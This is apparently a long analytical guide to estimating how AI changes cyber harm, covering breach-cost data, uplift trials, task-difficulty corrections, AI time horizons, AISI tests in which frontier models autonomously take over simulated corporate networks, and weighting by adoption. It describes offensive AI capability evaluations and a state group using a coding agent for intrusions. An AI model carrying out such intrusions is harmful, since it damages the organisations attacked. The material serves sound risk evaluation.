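Labour also accounts for part of the difference. The total in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* includes the work of in-house and external investigators. A longer breach can require more of that work, so its cost would rise even if the intruder did no further damage. An evaluator who also adds analysts' saved wages could count the same hours twice.

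IBM acknowledges in the 2025 edition that its sample was not scientific, so nobody can calculate margins of error from it. IBM also could not determine how much the factors it left out might explain the results. People at the affected organisations estimated the costs, and the averages exclude breaches of fewer than 2,960 or more than 113,620 records.

IBM's results on AI also suggest that speed explains only part of the difference in breach costs. Organisations that made extensive use of AI and automation in security had breaches that cost $1.93 million less and were 65 days shorter than those of organisations that used none, according to eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). With an elasticity between 0.2 and 0.5, taking 65 days off an average breach would save only $300,000 to $700,000. The remaining $1.2 million or more must come from something else. AI may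 limit damage in other ways, or the organisations that use it may already have had larger security budgets and better defences.

The Indian results are even harder to explain by speed. In IBM's *India Records its Highest Average Cost of a Data Breach 2026* (2026), organisations with extensive automation had costs a third lower than those with none. Those with extensive automation identified breaches in 175 days instead of 236, but took 81 days to contain them instead of 75. If speed explained the whole difference in cost, the elasticity of cost with respect to total time would be about 2, at least four times the estimate from the global data.

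Insurance claims are another source of evidence, although a security company paid for this study too. Adam's *Quantifying ROI* describes a survey that the research firm Vanson Bourne carried out for Sophos. It covered 282 claims by 232 organisations, which fell into three groups according to their defences.

| Defences at the time of the attack | Median claim | Predicted recovery from ransomware |
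|---|---|---|
| Basic protection software on computers | $3 million | 40 days |
| Detection tools run by the organisation's own staff | $500,000 | 55 days |
| Outside specialists who monitor and respond around the clock | $75,000 | 3 days |

Sophos sells the outside service that performed best. The statistical models adjusted for industry, size and general level of security, but organisations that pay for constant monitoring may differ in ways the survey did not record. The middle group also took longer to recover than the first but claimed one-sixth as much, so recovery time cannot explain the pattern in claims. More damaging attacks also take longer to recover from, so some of the causation runs from loss to recovery time.

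Timings in records of individual incidents can be unreliable. *When to Invest in Security?* (2017) examined incident records that gave discovery and containment times, and in some cases costs. In many records, the containment time was shorter than the discovery time, which should be impossible because both are measured from the first break-in and containment comes after discovery. The paper suggests that people had entered the time they spent on recovery instead of the time to containment.

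A better study would use delays unrelated to the difficulty of the attack. An alert that arrives behind 40 others waits longer than an identical one on a quiet morning. A company that monitors thousands of customers could compare the losses after long and short waits, although it would need many alerts because so few lead to a loss.

Until someone does this, a calculation for a typical data breach should use a range of elasticities from 0 to 0.5. The association in IBM's data suggests a value of roughly 0.2 or 0.3, but the range should include zero because none of this evidence isolates the effect of speed.

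### When the attacker has a deadline

A single elasticity also assumes that losses grow smoothly with time. But in many attacks, the loss depends mainly on whether defenders act before a particular moment, such as when the intruder copies or locks the files.

Stolfo describes an experiment funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which 39 people with advanced computing knowledge posed as intruders using stolen passwords. Researchers had planted decoy documents that raised an alarm when opened. The decoys exposed 98 per cent of the intruders within 10 minutes, and none had time to get the files out. This is better evidence of how speed prevents harm than a comparison of average breach costs, though real intruders might work faster or recognise the decoys.

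The queue model can show how much depends on the deadline. In that model, the chance that a response takes longer than *t* hours is

*exp(−t ÷ mean response time in hours)*

Suppose attackers need 30 minutes after the first alert to do their damage. If the team that receives 9 alerts an hour worked without AI, 61 per cent of attackers would finish in time. Only 7 per cent would if the team used AI, so the time saved would prevent most of the loss.

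With a much shorter or longer deadline, the same improvement achieves very little. Mandiant found that the median time between a break-in and the hand-off to a second criminal group was more than 8 hours in 2022 and 22 seconds in 2025. The team in the example would have beaten an 8-hour deadline almost every time even without AI. It would miss a 22-second deadline 99 per cent of the time without AI and 97 per cent with it. The team could still stop the second group after the hand-off but before it did any damage.

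### Missed attacks convert more directly

Estimating harm averted takes fewer assumptions when a trial measures how many attacks defenders miss. Harm averted is then the number of extra attacks caught times the average loss from a missed attack, and the calculation doesn't require a wage or an elasticity.

Suppose an organisation's staff report 50 malicious emails a year, and each one that analysts miss costs $20,000. In Bono's phishing trial, the control group caught 79 per cent, which would mean 10.5 misses a year. Analysts with an agent that made no mistakes caught 88 per cent, which would mean 6 misses and $90,000 of harm averted. When the agent made mistakes at a realistic rate, analysts caught 70 per cent, though the difference from the control group was not statistically significant. That rate would mean 15 misses and $90,000 of extra harm, a possible increase that a measure of time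 savings alone would not show.

Getting past the defenders is one of the steps attackers have to complete, so the miss rate is also part of the attack chain. If misses fall from 21 to 12 per cent and nothing else changes, the attacker's chance of completing the whole chain falls by 43 per cent. This puts the defenders' result in the same terms as the attackers' completion rates. The main complication is that a later defence might stop an attack the analysts missed, so the average loss per miss should include misses that cause no loss.

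If investigating a false alarm costs $80, a $20,000 miss costs as much as 250 false alarms. Bono's trial reflected this difference modestly, giving participants four points for correctly identifying a malicious email and one for a harmless email. The right ratio depends on the organisation's losses.

Large numbers of false alarms can still cause harm by using up analysts' time. For the team with 1,000 alerts a day, 15 extra false alarms that each took a senior analyst two hours would cancel the 30 hours saved each day. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people who work in security operations centres. One manager described an AI model that kept flagging routine nightly backups as suspicious because it lacked information about the company's schedule.

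The harm from a false alarm also depends on the response to it. One analyst in the study argued that acting late was riskier than acting wrongly, since an administrator can unlock a wrongly blocked account the next day. Another considered automated responses too dangerous. Both could be right about their own workplaces, because blocking an office worker's account does far less harm than disconnecting a hospital system.

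### Where the freed time goes

The calculations so far assume that the team spends all its saved time investigating alerts. If managers cut analysts' hours by 30 per cent instead, the team will still investigate 600 alerts a day. The organisation saves $767,000 a year on defence, and harm averted is zero. If the organisation keeps half of the freed hours, the team can investigate 729 alerts a day, and harm averted is half of what the table shows.

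Companies that monitor security for other organisations may be especially likely to use the saved time to cut costs. Thurner and colleagues' interviewees felt that competition left them little choice but to adopt AI. If every provider saves the same amount of time, customers may get lower fees instead of more thorough investigations.

The interviews also suggest that much of the saved time comes from work that does not directly stop attacks. Participants valued AI most for repetitive tasks such as writing reports and summarising threat news, and a majority rejected it for core decisions such as detecting and analysing incidents. Writing a report 20 minutes faster does not contain the intruder any sooner, so it reduces harm only if the analyst spends the saved time on another alert. Some teams seem to redirect their time this way. One engineer said that junior analysts now ask an AI tool their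 questions, which frees senior staff for more important work.

Even when analysts spend the saved time on likely attacks, the results may not improve. In Bono's trial, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts spent 53 per cent longer on malicious emails. They confirmed 88 per cent of the malicious emails that the agent had correctly flagged, compared with 82 per cent for the control group. The difference was not statistically significant, so the extra time may have helped a little or not at all.

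Other uses of the saved time could prevent more harm than a closer look at the same alerts. Sophos found that 91 per cent of ransomware attacks began outside office hours, which it defines as 8am to 6pm on weekdays. If attacks were spread evenly through the week, the figure would be about 70 per cent. A team with nobody on duty at night might gain more by moving some of its freed hours to nights than by speeding up its day shift. Staff could also spend the time fixing software flaws, which would prevent some intrusions. According to IBM, half of the breached organisations in its 2026 study used AI agents to hunt for threats, respond to them or contain them, but only 18 per cent used them to find and manage flaws.

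The same saved hour can prevent a lot of harm or none, so a trial of a defensive tool should record what analysts do with the time. Researchers could give teams a full day's queue of alerts, more than they can handle, with a few real intrusions among them, and count how many intrusions the teams fail to catch.

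## Correct for task difficulty

A trial measures uplift on the tasks its organisers chose, but real attackers and defenders may face harder or easier ones. Even if an AI system adds the same amount of ability on every task, it can more than double the success rate on one and barely change it on another. An evaluator has to adjust a trial's result for the difference in difficulty before applying it to real attacks.

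### The ability curve

People who design exams often assume that the chance of success follows an S-shaped logistic curve:

*Probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(difficulty − ability))*

Someone whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The curve is steepest at that point and flattens out near 0 and 100 per cent. The table shows how one extra unit of ability changes the success rate on three tasks. Without AI, the person's ability is four units below the hard task's difficulty, equal to the medium task's and three units above the easy task's.

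| Task | Success without AI | Success with AI | Rise in percentage points | Ratio of success rates | Ratio of odds | Fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1.8% | 4.7% | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3% |
| Medium | 50% | 73% | 23 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 46% |
| Easy | 95.3% | 98.2% | 2.9 | 1.03 | 2.7 | 62% |

The gain is largest on the medium task when measured in percentage points, but largest on the hard task when measured as a ratio. The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) rise by the same factor on all three tasks.

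The last column matters most for defenders, because their failures let attackers in. If defenders catch 95 per cent of attacks, one more unit of ability raises that rate by 3 percentage points but removes 62 per cent of the misses. The same gain in ability therefore makes the largest proportional difference to attackers on tasks they usually fail, and to defenders on tasks they usually succeed at.

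The choice of measure also changes the ranking of real results. In the Cloud Security Alliance's study, AI raised accuracy on the first alert from 86 to 97 per cent. In CSIRO's study of network traffic, it raised the share of intrusions caught from 59 to 75 per cent. CSIRO's gain is larger in points (16 against 11) and as a ratio (1.27 against 1.13). But the Cloud Security Alliance's gain is larger as an odds ratio (5.3 against 2.1) and as a reduction in errors (79 against 39 per cent).

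### Applying a result to a different target

The harm AI enables depends on the number of extra successful attacks, which is the number of attempts times the percentage-point rise in success rate at the real target. But the rise measured in a trial applies only at that trial's level of difficulty. If AI adds the same ability at every level, the odds ratio (the odds of success with AI divided by the odds without it) stays constant. An evaluator can multiply the real target's odds without AI by the trial's odds ratio, then convert the result into a probability.

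In the Shenzhen trial, the success rate for reaching the internal network rose from 15 to 65 per cent, which multiplies the odds of success by 10.5. The table compares three ways of applying that result.

| Real success rate without AI | With AI, same ratio of odds | With AI, same ratio of success rates | With AI, same rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 4.3% | 51% |
| 15% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
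| 50% | 91% | 217% (impossible) | 100% |

The earlier estimate of $333 million in harm enabled, on a baseline loss of $100 million, assumed a constant ratio between success rates with and without AI. If the odds ratio is constant instead, harm enabled would be about $860 million if real intruders succeed 1 per cent of the time without AI, and $83 million if they succeed half the time.

The constant odds ratio is still an assumption, and AI may help a lot with one kind of task and not at all with another. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Average success rose from 85 to 100 per cent on finding and exploiting software flaws, but only from 51 to 52 per cent on evading detection. The improvement on software flaws would be a poor guide to how much the newer model helps against a target where the main obstacle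 is avoiding detection.

### When almost everyone fails or succeeds

A small trial can easily miss uplift on a hard task. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting one unit of extra ability at the usual 5 per cent significance level, researchers would need about 66 people per group for the medium task and about 570 for the hard one. RAND had roughly 78 per group, and almost nobody completed its harder attack chains.

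Even if none of the 78 people in the trial completed a chain, the true completion rate could plausibly be as high as 3.8 per cent. In the earlier example of 1,000 criminals making 20,000 attempts a year, that would mean up to 760 successful attacks.

Researchers can get more information from the same participants by measuring how far each one gets through the attack chain, or by choosing tasks that the comparison group completes about half the time. Aguirre and colleagues recommend concentrating on the bottlenecks where a little uplift could quickly lead to more successful attacks. Partial progress should not count as harm, though, because an attacker who completes 20 of 30 steps may still have stolen nothing.

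Very easy tasks cause the opposite problem. GPT-6 Astra's 100 per cent on software flaws is 15 points above its predecessor's score, but a perfect score cannot show how hard the tasks must be before the model starts to fail. Harder tests can show this. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra solved one scenario that no OpenAI model had solved before but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. If no harder test is available, researchers can compare how long each model takes and what it costs to run.

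### Speeding up part of a response

Defenders' time savings need a similar correction, because a trial may cover only the parts of a response that AI speeds up. If routine tasks take 40 per cent of response time and AI halves them, the whole response gets only 20 per cent shorter. Even if AI did the routine tasks instantly, the response would take 60 per cent as long as before. The general formula, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law, is

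*New time = old time × (1 − share affected + share affected ÷ speed-up)*

With a response elasticity of 0.3, a 20 per cent cut in response time prevents 6.5 per cent of the loss. Applying the 50 per cent saving to the whole response would give 19 per cent, almost three times as much.

AI can also slow down the harder parts of the work. In Microsoft's first Copilot trial, professionals using it took 26 per cent longer to answer questions about how to respond to the attack. If such decisions take 10 per cent of response time, that delay would reduce the overall saving from 20 to 17.4 per cent.

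Speeding up a step prevents no harm if that step was not delaying the response. Suppose an analyst has to wait an hour for permission to disconnect a server and spends 40 minutes of that hour writing a report. AI could cut the writing to 10 minutes, but the analyst would still have to wait the full hour to disconnect the server.

The mix of incidents also affects how much loss a time saving prevents. A team might handle 950 routine incidents a year, at one hour each, and 50 difficult ones, at ten hours each. If AI halves the time on routine incidents, the team's total working time falls by a third. But if the difficult incidents cause 90 per cent of the losses, the faster handling prevents only about 2 per cent of losses at the same elasticity. Applying the one-third saving to every incident would give an estimate of 11 per cent. The team could probably prevent more by moving the 475 freed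 hours to the difficult incidents, which would almost double the time it spends on them.

### Human time as a scale of difficulty

An evaluator needs a common scale of difficulty to compare attackers' tasks with defenders'. One candidate is the time a human expert takes. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI, uses that scale in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* to define a model's time horizon. A 50 per cent horizon of three hours means the model should succeed half the time at tasks that take experts three hours.

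Researchers estimate a horizon by running a model on many tasks and fitting a logistic curve to its successes, using human time as the measure of difficulty. In a simple version of the curve, the odds of success equal the 50 per cent horizon divided by the time an expert needs. A model with a three-hour horizon would then succeed at 75 per cent of one-hour tasks and 25 per cent of nine-hour tasks. Real curves can be steeper or flatter.

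*AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* applied METR's method to hacking tasks and found a 50 per cent horizon of six minutes for the best models it tested, which included OpenAI's o3. By early 2026 the horizon had reached 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex and 3.2 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, according to a Lyptus Research study quoted by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 452*. The study also found that horizons had doubled every 5.7 months among models released since 2024. Ten professional security experts took part, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

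The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a stricter standard of 80 per cent success, which gives shorter horizons. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 16 minutes. In February 2026 AISI estimated that horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then performed well above the trend.

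A doubling every 4.7 months makes the horizon almost six times longer in a year, and on the simple curve the odds of success at any given task rise by the same factor. If a model succeeds 1.8 per cent of the time, its successors would succeed 9.7 per cent of the time after one year and 39 per cent after two. This gives a rough idea of how quickly a test result goes out of date, but the trend describes AI working alone, while the RAND and Shenzhen trials tested people using AI.

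AISI's tasks are now too easy to measure the strongest models' horizons precisely. Mythos Preview completed all six tasks that take experts more than eight hours on every attempt, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) per task. Without that limit, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. AISI had also timed experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and used estimates for the rest. METR has had similar trouble with AI research tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues described AI research capabilities as "getting harder to measure" in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026).

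Even a precise horizon would be an imperfect measure of difficulty for AI. AISI points out that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, yet easily completes others that people find hard. Bengio and colleagues call this "jagged" performance. The scale may also fail to transfer from attack to defence. Incidents in Microsoft's live-operations study took 58 minutes on average, and the simple curve predicts that a model with a 3.2-hour horizon would resolve about 77 per cent of them alone. But researchers measured that horizon on hacking tasks, and the curve cannot show whether the same horizon applies to incident response.

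Tasks that take the same number of hours can also cause different amounts of harm. An expert might spend three hours solving a practice puzzle or shutting down a hospital's computers. An attacker who finds a flaw in three hours may be able to use it against thousands of organisations, each of which has to install the fix. The time a person needs can help an evaluator match two tasks by difficulty, but converting either result into harm still requires the number of attempts and the average loss.

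### AI agents on simulated networks

Tests of whole attacks are closer to what an evaluator needs than tests of separate skills. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 computers. An AI agent has to complete 32 steps to reach a protected database. These steps include stealing passwords and moving between parts of the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

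In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first full completions by any model. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* described a harder network with stronger security and no planted way in. The table combines the two tests.

| Model | Simulated network | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | None; 16 of 32 steps on average |
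| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10; 22 steps on average |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 at first, 3 of 10 in later results |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The first GPT-5.5 result comes from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Ten runs give only a rough estimate, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for 6 successes in 10 attempts is 26 to 88 per cent. The two versions of Mythos Preview may therefore differ less than their scores do.

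GPT-5.6 Sol's results changed sharply with task difficulty. It nearly completed The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, but failed every attempt at Zero Energy. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, solved Zero Energy in every run that finished. Completion rates alone cannot show how much better GPT-6 Astra is than GPT-5.6 Sol, or whether GPT-6.2 Astra is better still. Time and cost do distinguish the two Astra models. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports a median of 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

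These rates also depend on the computing budget, so they are hard to interpret without knowing it. Mythos Preview kept making progress on The Last Ones up to AISI's limit of 100 million tokens per run, and AISI expected it to do better with more. GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different instructions, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

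Attackers can also spend money on repeated attempts. If each run has an independent 30 per cent chance of success, there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one of five runs will succeed. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a 100-million-token run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker model that anyone can download. For the price of one run with Opus, an attacker could buy about 70 with DeepSeek. But the extra runs would achieve little if the model got stuck at the same step each time, and on a real network a failed attempt could alert the defenders.

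### From a simulated network to a real one

The Last Ones had no active defenders, and the agents lost nothing by setting off alerts. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers, but no security team watched the network or responded. AISI therefore could not tell whether the models would have avoided detection or kept access long enough to do damage. Tests with an active AI defender could help answer those questions.

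The agents also skipped some of the work of breaking in. The Last Ones starts after the attacker has gained access to the network. On Zero Energy, a configuration error let the models reach internal services that they should have had to break into. AISI had also switched off a Windows security feature because it did not work well in the simulation. In both Zero Energy and a real attack, the attacker has to do more than take control of computers. A criminal still has to steal something valuable or force the victim to pay.

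Anterola and colleagues use The Last Ones as a stand-in for AI's ability to carry out long attacks, but they warn that it does not directly estimate how often real crimes succeed. An evaluator can get closer to a real success rate by multiplying the test result by the chances of completing the parts the test left out. All the figures below except the first are invented, and each assumes the attacker has completed the stages above it.

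| Stage | Chance of success | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Take over the network, once inside and with nobody watching | 60% | 60% |
| Get inside in the first place | 20% | 12% |
| Avoid being stopped by defenders | 30% | 3.6% |
| Turn control of the network into a loss for the victim | 50% | 1.8% |

The evaluator should estimate the chance of getting inside for the same kind of target as the one in the test. In this example, a model that took over the simulated network every time would raise the final rate only from 1.8 to 3 per cent, while raising the chance of avoiding defenders from 10 to 60 per cent would raise it from 0.6 to 3.6 per cent. So once models complete most of their runs, another test without defenders would do little to improve the estimate.

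Other corrections raise the estimated attacker success rate. AISI calls its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better software around the model, a larger budget or human guidance could improve them. Many real targets may also be easier. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) describes AI models that reached real companies' systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. Real networks are usually larger than Zero Energy and often include cloud services, which gives attackers more ways in but also more to search through.

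AISI ran the Zero Energy tests with the models' safeguards against hacking disabled, so the results apply only to attackers who can get similar access. The institute also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. To estimate uplift from the completion rate of AI working alone, an evaluator has to compare that rate with what attackers could already do. If criminals succeed in 1 per cent of attempts on similar targets without AI and 1.8 per cent with it, only the extra 0.8 percentage points count towards the harm enabled.

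## Scale up by population and adoption

Correcting for difficulty gives AI's effect on one attacker or one organisation. The simplest way to get a total for society is to multiply that effect by the number of people who use AI, but this weights every user equally, even though some cause or prevent far more harm than others.

Suppose an organisation expects to lose $500,000 a year to attacks, and an analyst with AI cuts that by 10 per cent. The analyst averts $50,000 of harm a year. An engineer at a software company uses the same AI system to fix a flaw in a program that 10,000 organisations run. Each organisation had a one-in-1,000 chance per year of losing $200,000 through that flaw. If 60 per cent of them install the patch, the engineer averts $1.2 million of harm a year, or 24 times as much as the analyst.

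Some analysts also protect many organisations. Ten of the 25 people Thurner and colleagues interviewed worked for companies that monitor other organisations' systems, so any time they save could benefit many customers.

Attackers differ at least as much. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's coding agent against roughly 30 organisations in 2025. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. A headcount would give this group the same weight as an equal number of teenagers trying out a chatbot.

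### Weight each group by its losses

A better method divides the population into groups and weights each one by the losses it bears:

*Fall in total loss = sum over groups of (share of losses × adoption rate × cut in each adopter's loss)*

The amount by which a tool reduces an industry's losses depends on the share of those losses its adopters bear, which can differ from their share of firms. Suppose 40 per cent of firms adopt a tool, and each cuts its expected annual loss by 10 per cent. The industry's losses fall by 2 per cent if the adopters bear 20 per cent of them, and by 8 per cent if they bear 80 per cent. Multiplying the 10 per cent reduction by the share of firms would give 4 per cent in both cases. In an industry that loses $1 billion a year, that would put the harm averted at $40 million, when adopters who bear 20 per cent of the losses avert $20 million.

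The losses should include those that an attack on one firm causes at others. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) describes an attack that stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for five weeks in 2025 and affected more than 5,000 suppliers. The company reported £196 million in costs, while the estimated loss to the British economy was £1.9 billion. An evaluator who used only the company's own costs would count about a tenth of that estimated loss.

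The same formula works for attackers, with the share of losses that each group causes. The figures in this table are invented.

| Attackers | Share of all attackers | Share of losses they cause | Share using AI | Rise in losses caused by each user | Rise in total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organised groups | 10% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 8% |
| Novices | 90% | 20% | 90% | 50% | 9% |

Total losses rise by 17 per cent. Weighting by headcount would give 41.5 per cent, because most attackers in the example are novices who cause little harm.

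Using losses also means the evaluator doesn't have to count existing attackers. But the formula leaves out people who attack only because AI makes it possible, since they cause no losses in the baseline without AI. The evaluator has to estimate their number, attempts, success rate and average loss separately.

### When attacks move to other victims

A tool that protects one organisation may send the attacker to another. If half of the attacks that the adopters avoid move to other victims and cost the same there, the industry's losses fall by 1 per cent instead of 2. If the displaced attacks cost twice as much at their new targets, the losses don't fall at all.

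Displacement can also distort a comparison between adopters and non-adopters. Suppose each group loses $100 million a year. A tool cuts the adopters' losses to $90 million, but half of the avoided harm moves to the non-adopters, whose losses rise to $105 million. The adopters' losses are now 14 per cent lower than the non-adopters', but the combined loss has fallen by only 2.5 per cent, from $200 million to $195 million.

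There is little evidence on how often attacks move to other targets. The World Economic Forum warns that attackers can break into a less-protected supplier to reach a larger company, but does not measure how often this happens. An evaluator should therefore try a range of values for the share of attacks that move, including zero and one half.

The right value probably depends on what limits the number of attacks. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) argues that before AI the main limit was a shortage of skilled people. If so, an attacker who gives up on one firm has time to try another, and displacement should be common. AI agents weaken that limit. An attacker who has the capacity to attack both firms will do so anyway, so protecting one doesn't bring extra attacks on the other. AI agents may therefore reduce displacement even as they increase the total number of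 attacks.

### How many defenders use AI?

Survey estimates of AI adoption in cybersecurity vary widely. The largest survey is in *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025), for which ISC2, a membership body for the profession, questioned 16,029 people in July and August 2025. It found that 28 per cent had integrated AI security tools into their operations, 19 per cent were testing them and 22 per cent were evaluating them. The World Economic Forum's report, published five months later, puts adoption at 77 per cent of organisations. Tarre (2026), in *AI adoption rises as cybersecurity staff feel squeezed*, reports a survey figure of 83 per cent, which includes organisations that only plan to adopt AI.

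Some of the difference may reflect real growth, but differing definitions probably explain most of it. Adding the teams that were testing or evaluating tools raises ISC2's figure to 69 per cent. The World Economic Forum's figure covers any use of AI for security. The most common use is detecting phishing, which need not involve an assistant like those in the trials.

The choice of adoption rate has a large effect on the total. GovAI estimates that businesses lose about $200 billion a year. If adopters had typical losses and each cut them by 10 per cent, they would avert $5.6 billion in harm at 28 per cent adoption and $15.4 billion at 77 per cent. The adoption rate should describe the kind of tool that the trial tested, so 28 per cent is the safer starting point for an assistant like Security Copilot.

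A smaller survey by ISC2 (2025) breaks adoption down by size.

| Employees | Security teams that had integrated AI tools |
|---|---|
| 1–99 | 20% |
| 100–499 | 33% |
| 500–2,499 | 20% |
| 2,500–9,999 | 33% |
| 10,000 or more | 37% |

Adoption is highest in the largest organisations but doesn't rise steadily with size. The survey had only 436 respondents. If they were spread evenly over the five groups, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the adoption gap between the largest and smallest organisations would run from about 4 to 30 percentage points. The World Economic Forum also found higher adoption among companies with more revenue, and lower adoption among small companies, governments and charities.

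This gap affects the total less than the definition of adoption does. Suppose only the largest and smallest organisations suffered losses. Adoption weighted by losses would be 34 per cent if the largest bore 80 per cent of them, and 23 per cent if the smallest did.

Adoption rates are also a poor measure of how much people use a tool. Thurner and colleagues recruited only people with experience of AI language models, but eight of the 25 used them every day and three only about once a month. In a survey of 856 professionals who use AI at work, ISC2 (2026) found that 63 per cent had spent more time checking its output over the past year. Nearly nine in ten had seen AI recommendations lead to wrong outcomes at their organisations. If people check AI's work more carefully on the job than they did in a trial, the trial overstates the time saved.

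The 2025 figures are probably already too low. According to SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026), the share of cybersecurity job adverts in the G7 countries that listed AI skills rose from 14.2 to 28.5 per cent in a year. But employers may ask for these skills well before their teams use them.

The size of the defender workforce matters mainly because it affects how teams use the time they save. ASIS International's *Cyber Practitioners Look to Become More Strategic, Build Non-Technical Skill Sets* reported that workforce growth had stalled in 2024. The next year, ISC2 stopped estimating how many more professionals employers needed, because respondents had come to care more about skills shortages than staff shortages. Only 34 per cent said their teams had the right number of staff. An understaffed team is more likely to spend saved time on alerts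 it used to skip, but it may also have nobody free to install the tool.

### How many attackers are there?

There is no reliable count of attackers. Murphy and Stone write that there are many trained attackers but far fewer than vulnerable companies, and they give no number. Estimates of how many attackers use AI come mostly from online forums and security companies' reports, which disagree.

The security company Group-IB, which sells protection against criminal use of AI, says that criminals have adopted AI strikingly fast and that it is now part of their core infrastructure. Its evidence includes 23,621 opening posts and 298,231 replies about AI abuse on criminal forums in 2025. We can't tell from these counts how many people have adopted AI. The replies could have come from 3,000 people who wrote about 100 each or from 30,000 who wrote about ten, and someone who asks about a tool may never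 use it. Replies had already passed 300,000 in 2023, when models were much weaker, so the volume of discussion is a poor guide to how much AI helps attackers.

Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, using a database of more than 100 million posts from criminal communities. They found that most criminals lacked the skills or resources to do anything new with AI, according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*. AI helped most with hiding patterns that defenders look for and with running social media bots for harassment and fraud. A smaller study, quoted by Schneier (2026) in *How Hackers Are Thinking About AI*, analysed more than 160 forum conversations over seven months and found growing curiosity about AI, along with doubts about whether it works and whether it is safe for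 criminals to use.

The academic studies are more convincing than a count of posts because they examine what criminals say about their use of AI. But people who are good at using AI for crime have reasons not to discuss it on a forum, and state-sponsored groups have even less reason to post there. Hughes and colleagues published in March 2026, before the release of several much more capable models. Their results are good evidence that most forum users had gained little from AI by then, but weak evidence about skilled groups or about attackers at the end of 2026.

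Reports of real attacks cover those groups better, but rarely show what AI contributed. Bengio and colleagues cite security companies that recorded a 32 per cent rise in identity-based attacks in the first half of 2025 and an 87 per cent rise in ransomware attacks on industrial organisations over a year. They find strong evidence that criminals and state-sponsored groups use AI, but conclude that its effect on the number of attacks is unknown. Better detection could explain some of the increases. They think AI very likely contributed to the growth of phishing, while its contribution to data theft appears limited.

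None of these sources supports a single adoption rate for attackers. An evaluator could use a wide range, such as 10 to 90 per cent, and check whether the decision changes within it. If it does, it would be more useful to find out which groups cause most of the losses, and whether they use AI, than to count more forum posts.

### Organisations slow to adopt

Total losses can fall while one group's losses rise. Murphy and Stone argue that this is likely for "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, spend little on security and struggle to follow good practice. They cite a UK government survey in which only 40 per cent of businesses used two-factor authentication (a second check besides a password) and only 19 per cent had given any staff cybersecurity training in the past year.

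Murphy and Stone argue that these organisations have mostly escaped serious attacks because attackers had better uses for their time. Skilled attackers were scarce and risked arrest. AI makes each attack cheaper, lets less skilled people attack, and may remove clues that investigators use to identify attackers. Organisations that relied on being overlooked will therefore face more attacks. They will also gain less from defensive AI, because they need money and staff to connect it to their own mix of systems and to act on what it finds.

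Large companies can have the same problem. In 2017 Equifax, an American credit agency with its own security staff, fixed a known flaw in most of its systems but missed one old application. Attackers used it to steal records on about 148 million Americans, and the company took 76 days to notice. Murphy and Stone accept that AI could have found the forgotten application. But auditors had told Equifax years earlier to keep an accurate list of its systems and to automate its patching, and it had not finished doing so. It might also have failed to act fully on better information from AI.

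One reply is that these organisations can benefit without adopting AI tools themselves. If a software company uses AI to find and fix flaws, its customers get the fixes. Cloud providers can install them automatically, and vendors often add AI features to existing products through routine updates. The next table uses invented figures to compare these indirect benefits with those of tools that organisations have to buy and run.

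| Group and source of protection | Share of losses | Share reached | Cut in loss for those reached | Fall in total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-resourced organisations, own tools | 60% | 80% | 15% | 7.2% |
| Trailing organisations, own tools | 40% | 20% | 5% | 0.4% |
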